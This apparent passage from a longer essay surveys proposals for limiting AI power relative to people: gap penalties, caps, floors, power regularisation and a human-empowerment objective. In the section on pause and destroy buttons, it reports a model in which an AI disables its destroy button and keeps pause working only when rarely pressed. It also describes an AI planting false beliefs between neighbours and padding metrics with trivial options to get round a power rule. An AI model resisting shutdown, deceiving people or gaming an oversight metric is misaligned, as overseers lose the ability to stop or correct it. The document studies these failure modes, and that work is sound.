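An AI designer doesn't need to settle this dispute, because people may want a smaller gap for their own safety. If p is the chance that the AI turns hostile, people can expect 0.80 − 0.50p after the discovery and 0.50 − 0.05p without it, so the discovery is better for them when p is below two-thirds. Even if the AI is certain to turn hostile, the discovery leaves people with 0.30, so cutting both sides to 0.20 is worse for them than making the discovery.

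One repair is to reward people's own power as well. Grieco's formula for states, which subtracts k times the gap from a state's own payoff, would do this. The discovery then scores 0.80 − 0.15k, which is higher than the starting score of 0.50 as long as k is below 2. Cutting both sides to 0.20 scores 0.20 whatever k is. But the designer has to choose k, which determines how large a benefit people must forgo to keep the AI from getting ahead.

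The unrepaired gap penalty is safest in contests that are close to Stavrianos's constant-sum games, such as lawsuits, because an AI that pulls ahead in them has usually taken something from its rival. In medical research, by contrast, the penalty may apply to an AI for finding a cure.

### What caps and floors cost

A cap limits what people can gain from the AI. If the benefits of the discovery came in proportion to the AI's growth, stopping the AI at 0.60 would leave people at about 0.57 instead of 0.80. The cap also doesn't protect people from other losses. An AI at 0.60 could take them from 0.50 to 0.10 and still comply. Ten AIs that each stayed below the cap might together be stronger than one that broke it.

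The cost of a stand-alone floor is the cost of keeping people able to manage without the AI, such as the pay of the town's backup surgeons. The floor doesn't limit the AI's power, so an AI a thousand times stronger than people would satisfy it as long as people could manage without the AI. For the same reason, the floor doesn't protect people from an AI that stays and turns hostile.

A worst-case floor makes relative power matter only where the AI could use it against people. People can meet the floor by weakening the AI, restricting what it can reach or strengthening themselves. In the table, the floor rules out the discovery because people would have only 0.30 against a hostile AI. They could go ahead if they also added protections that raised this to 0.40. But protections that hold against a slightly stronger AI may be useless against one a thousand times stronger. If none would hold,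 people could meet the floor only by keeping the AI weaker, and the floor would work like a cap.

Both floors also leave everything above the minimum unprotected. With a floor of 0.40, an AI could take people from 0.80 to 0.41 without breaking the rule. A designer would therefore need to raise the floor as people's lives improved, or combine it with an ordinary penalty for lost options.

### Power regularisation

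Researchers have already trained software agents to limit the power that others have over them. Li and Dennis (2023), in *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, studied teams in which one agent's failure or betrayal could ruin the result for everyone. Their method, power regularisation, makes each agent less vulnerable to its partners in exchange for a slightly lower score.

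They defined agent j's power over agent i as

(i's expected score if everyone acts as usual) − (i's expected score if j takes the action that is worst for i, once),

where everyone goes back to acting as usual after j's one harmful action. At every step, agent i loses λ times this amount from its reward. If there are several partners, the penalty uses the average of their powers over i.

The definition counts only harm that j could have avoided. If i loses 10 points whatever j does, j has no power over i.

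In a simple game that Li and Dennis use as an illustration, an agent can choose X, which scores 3 unless its partner reduces that to 0, or Y, which scores 2 whatever the partner does. With the penalty, X is worth 3 − 3λ and Y is worth 2, so the agent prefers Y if λ is above one-third. An agent without the penalty would make the same choice if it thought its partner would betray it with probability λ. The earlier calculation for the town had the same form, with 0.48 as the AI's power over the residents.

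Li and Dennis used this link with betrayal to prove that an equilibrium always exists. In an equilibrium, no agent can improve its penalised score by changing only its own strategy. They also found that the penalty must apply in every situation, including those that arise only after a betrayal. If agents considered only the power that others held at the start, they would stop guarding against a partner once it had betrayed them, because the calculation allows for only one betrayal.

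Two ways of training agents were tried. Sample Based Power Regularization sometimes replaces a partner's action with a harmful one, so that the agent learns from betrayals. Power Regularization via Intrinsic Motivation calculates at every step how much harm the partner could have done and subtracts a fraction of it from the agent's reward. The second method gives steadier results but needs a simulator that can return to the same moment and try a different action.

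The main tests used a version of the cooking game *Overcooked*. Two agents each had a private pot and shared a closer one. Either agent could spoil the other's soup in the shared pot by adding the wrong ingredient. In the time available, the pair could make nine soups if one of them used the shared pot, or eight if both used their private pots. In a second version, the wrong ingredient caused an explosion that subtracted 100,000 points. The table shows the results for the second training method.

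| Test | Training | Score | Power over the first agent | Power over the second agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoiled soup | Task only | 104.9 | 217 | 204 |
| Spoiled soup | With the penalty | 94.4 | 86 | 77 |
| Explosion | Task only | 104.7 | 139,950 | 242,364 |
| Explosion | With the penalty | 94.2 | 138 | 132 |

In the explosion test, the agents scored a tenth lower but were over a thousand times less exposed. The first training method left the agents about as exposed in the same test as they were without a penalty. Li and Dennis had set λ to 0.0001, so the agents rarely saw a betrayal during training.

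Power regularisation also has a levelling-down problem, because other agents have no power over an agent with nothing to lose. In one variant, the agents ran out of training time before they had learned to cook, and their score and power were both 0. The task reward gives agents an incentive to avoid this outcome.

These results suggest that safety requires little sacrifice when a safe alternative is nearly as good, as the private pots were. They apply less well to people facing a stronger AI. Under the measure, a hostile partner does harm once and then cooperates again, but a hostile AI could keep doing harm. Li and Dennis left longer betrayals to future work. Their method also relies on the exposed agent to protect itself by choosing the private pot, and a town that has closed its human clinics no longer has such an alternative. A designer could instead penalize the AI for the power it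 holds over people, but Li and Dennis did not test that.

### Rewarding an AI for people's power

A designer could reward an AI for increasing people's power instead of penalising it for its own. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derived such an objective from conditions they thought any good measure should meet. The AI considers many goals each person might have, so it doesn't need to know what anyone actually wants. A goal here is a set of states of the world the person would be happy with.

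The first step is to calculate how capable a person is of reaching each goal. This capability, C, is the probability that the person reaches the goal, reduced a little for every step of delay. The calculation accounts for the person's likely mistakes and the AI's likely behaviour.

The next step combines these figures into the person's power, measured in bits:

I = log₂ (sum of C² over all goals).

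Someone who can attain any one of four goals with certainty has 2 bits of power. Someone with a 50 percent chance of attaining each of the four has 0 bits, because the squares of the four probabilities add up to 1. Squaring gives reliable options more weight, so two certain options count for more than four options with a 50 percent chance each. Heitzig and Potham set conditions that allow any exponent above 1, and they give several reasons for choosing 2.

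The last step for any given moment combines everyone's power:

P = −log₂ (sum of 2^(−ξI) over all people).

The number ξ sets how strongly the AI favours people with little power. Suppose ξ is 1 and two people have 1 bit each, so each can choose between two certain outcomes. If one of them loses that choice, no gain for the other can make up for it. But with three people, unlimited gains for two could outweigh the third person's loss. In general, the formula protects a person's last bit against gains by up to 2^ξ − 1 others who also start with 1 bit. Protecting it against gains by everyone else on Earth would require a ξ of about 33.

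The AI then considers how P would change over time under each action it could take. It prefers people's power to be steady and predictable. It usually, but not always, chooses the action with the best score. Heitzig and Potham included this randomness because their measure probably misses parts of what power means, and an AI that pursued it single-mindedly might damage those parts.

This objective has no levelling-down problem. If each person's chance of attaining every goal rises from 0.50 to 0.80, as in the discovery, each gains about 1.4 bits. If it falls to 0.20, each loses about 2.6 bits. The formula resembles Parfit's priority view because it gives more weight to people with less power without comparing anyone with the AI.

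### When the AI gains more than the people it helps

Because the objective has no term for the AI's power, an AI that pursues it may become much stronger than the people it empowers. Heitzig and Potham give the example of an AI that does research and shares all its findings. If only the AI can understand some of them, it gains more than people do. They call this inadvertent power-seeking but doubt it is a problem, because in such cases the AI's power grows along with people's.

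That reply is reasonable if the AI behaves as forecast. C measures expected options, so when the AI takes over the town and residents' chances stay at 0.50, their power in bits doesn't change. Their growing dependence on the AI would not lower the AI's score.

Heitzig and Potham suggest making the AI plan as though, at each step, it had a small chance of breaking down and doing nothing from then on, or of becoming corrupt and trying to reduce people's power. An AI that planned for a breakdown would have a reason to keep human doctors practicing, because people would need them afterwards. The measure would then count what people could do without the AI and what they could do if it worked against them, both of which it otherwise ignores.

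How much this helps depends on how likely the AI assumes a breakdown to be. Suppose that running the clinics would raise residents' chances from 0.50 to 0.60, but leave them with 0.20 if the AI broke down. In a simplified calculation with a single chance of breakdown, q, residents can expect 0.60 − 0.40q, which is more than 0.50 if q is below 25 percent. The AI would therefore still make people dependent on it if the benefits were large enough, whereas a stand-alone floor of 0.40 on their chances after a breakdown would forbid this. Designers could set q higher than the real risk, but that would make the AI more timid.

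An earlier version of the objective used the worst case differently. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) had the AI assume that people expect it to do the worst thing it has not promised to avoid. Someone who expects the worst won't let an AI invest their savings, but might if the AI commits to never risking more than 5 percent. Heitzig and Potham chose the assumption because it gives the AI a reason to make such commitments, not because they thought it was realistic. Their measure of people's power still depended on how the AI was forecast to behave, so it did not guarantee anyone a minimum level of power against a hostile AI.

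### Pause buttons and destroy buttons

An AI that aims to make people powerful may have a reason to stop them from destroying it. In a model by Heitzig and Potham, a person has more power while the AI is running than when it is paused or destroyed. The AI decides whether its pause and destroy buttons work. Each working button adds one bit to the person's power, since they can choose whether to press it. But the person loses the AI's help during a pause, and loses it permanently if they destroy the AI.

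For most of the values considered, the AI disabled the destroy button. It left the pause button working unless it expected the person to press a button too often or lose too much by pressing it. In one case, the person had about 100 bits of power with the AI's help and 90 without it. The AI then left the pause button working only if it expected the person to press it less than about once in every eleven opportunities.

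In this model, the more useful an AI becomes, the less willing it is to let people stop it. By Heitzig and Potham's approximation, an AI whose help was worth 100 bits instead of 10 would allow pausing only if it expected to be paused at less than about one in a hundred opportunities. The model also leaves out the possibility that the AI turns against people, which is when a destroy button is most valuable. An AI that assumed it might become corrupt would probably have more reason to keep the button working.

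Heitzig and Potham describe another behaviour that many people would object to. The AI might give people false beliefs about one another if this helped them attain more of their goals. For example, it could get two suspicious neighbours to cooperate by telling each that the other had already agreed.

All these results come from proofs, simple models and informal reasoning. They assume that the AI has an accurate model of the world and of how people behave, which is hard to build. Heitzig and Potham plan to develop methods for larger settings and call for independent researchers to look for ways the approach could fail.

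### Can anyone measure an AI's power?

Penalties based on a ratio, a gap or a cap all require measuring the AI's power. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) asks whether positions can be ranked by power when the agent's goals are unknown. A position clearly gives more power than another if it allows everything the other does and more. But most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proved that no complete ranking of positions can reliably predict which of two positions an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose.

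The proof compares two kinds of control, a veto and a boost. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. The holder of a veto can rule out any one of them, leaving the other nine equally likely. The holder of a boost can make any one outcome three times as likely as each of the others, giving it a 25 percent chance.

| Agent | Chance of a good outcome with the veto | With the boost |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please (only one outcome is bad) | 100% | 92% |
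| Hard to please (only one outcome is good) | 11% | 25% |

If people hold the veto and the AI holds the boost, nobody can say which is more powerful without knowing what each wants. A ratio of their powers therefore depends on an assumption about goals.

Tarsney makes an exception for absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Any agent, whatever its goals, would like absolute power at least as much as any other position, and near-absolute power is nearly as attractive. This favours a cap that only stops an AI from approaching complete control. Designers could recognise a breach of that cap without a full theory of power, but they would need one for a cap at a moderate level such as 0.60.

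People's own score can be misleading too. In Tarsney's example, friends are ordering a pizza, and each is so deferential that any of them could choose the toppings by speaking up. Each therefore has absolute power over the order. People would score very highly if an AI deferred to them in the same way, but only while it kept deferring.

Turner and colleagues' measure, POWER, has similar problems, since it depends on assumptions about how likely each possible goal is. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that a result about most possible goals is little evidence about an AI with particular goals. An AI that puts itself in a better position to achieve its goals might have a benign goal, such as saving the whales.

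Thorstad also shows how trivial options can distort the measure. In Turner and colleagues' models, an AI that shuts down enters a single state it can never leave, so shutdown offers very few options. Thorstad replaces that state with "Dreamland", a large network of states in which the AI does only harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it offers more options than the rest of the world, and the theory implies that most goals favour going there. A sensible AI would see that these states are all much the same, so the number of states is a poor guide to what an AI will do.

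An AI could use the same trick, adding trivial options, to get around a rule about relative power. Suppose a person can choose between two careers, which gives them 1 bit in Heitzig and Potham's measure. If an AI also lets them choose reliably among 1,024 wallpapers for their phone, and the list of goals includes every combination of career and wallpaper, they have 11 bits. An AI that had to keep a certain ratio between people's power and its own could offer more wallpapers whenever it gained a new factory.

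Heitzig and Potham recognise that the list of goals can distort their measure, because some goals come in many more variations than others. They consider treating every state of the world as a goal, but the result would then depend on how finely the AI's model divides the world into states. Their measure also allows for human error, which gives some protection. If a person chooses the right option about 20 times as often as any particular wrong one, having many options makes a wrong choice likely, so the AI would offer about 19.

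The choice of goals affects measured relative power even when none of the goals is trivial. Suppose people score 0.80 and an AI scores 0.90 on goals such as being fed, housed and healed, so the AI has about 1.1 times their power. If the designer adds an equal number of difficult mathematical goals, on which people score 0.01 and the AI scores 0.99, the averages become about 0.41 and 0.95. The AI now has about 2.3 times their power, though neither side's abilities have changed.

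A stand-alone floor avoids much of this difficulty, since it doesn't need a figure for the AI's power. The designer still has to list the goals that matter to people, but a town can find out whether its clinics work without the AI by turning it off for a day. A worst-case floor is harder to check, because someone has to estimate what a hostile AI could do, and people may not think of every method available to a system far more capable than they are. Checking what the AI can reach, such as bank accounts and power stations, may be easier than predicting how cleverly it would use them.

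### Whose power counts?

Comparing the power of "people" with that of "the AI" can hide a change in power among people. If an AI does whatever its owner asks, and the designer counts it as the owner's tool, then all of its power counts as human power, and a rule about human power relative to AI would not register a problem. Yet the owner's neighbours would be in much the same position as if the AI were acting for itself.

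Heitzig and Potham require their measure to treat everyone alike, so the AI gives no special weight to its owner. Suppose ξ is 1 and the owner and one neighbour have 1 bit of power each. If the AI raises the owner to 20 bits, P rises from 0 to almost 1. Any further gain for the owner would add almost nothing, but a second bit for the neighbour would raise P by 1 bit, so from then on the AI would prefer to help the neighbour.

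This may be fair, but few customers would pay for an AI that preferred to help strangers. In the gridworld experiment that rewarded an assistant for the combined empowerment of a user and a bystander, the user's reward similarly fell.

Heitzig and Potham describe a compromise in which the AI serves whoever is in charge of it, within limits. The AI could take an action only if people's expected long-term power would be at least as great as if their combined power stayed at today's level. They warn that such constraints might be impossible to satisfy. For instance, if a drought were about to reduce everyone's options whatever the AI did, every action might break the rule.

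The compromise also protects people only as a group, so one person's gain can offset another's loss. In a version of the example that ignores later effects, the AI could raise the owner's power from 1 bit to 20 while cutting the neighbour's from 1 bit to half a bit. P would rise from 0 to about 0.5, so the AI would be allowed to do this. The neighbour could previously be sure of attaining either of two goals, but might now have only an 84 percent chance with each. Setting ξ above 2 would forbid this exchange, but the same problem returns if enough other people gain. A high enough floor on each person's power would protect the neighbour however many others gained.

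Someone must also decide whom the rule covers. Heitzig and Potham expect disputes about who counts as human when an AI affects very large populations. Even without such disputes, a company might count only its customers, or a government only its citizens. The AI could then take options from everyone else without lowering its score.
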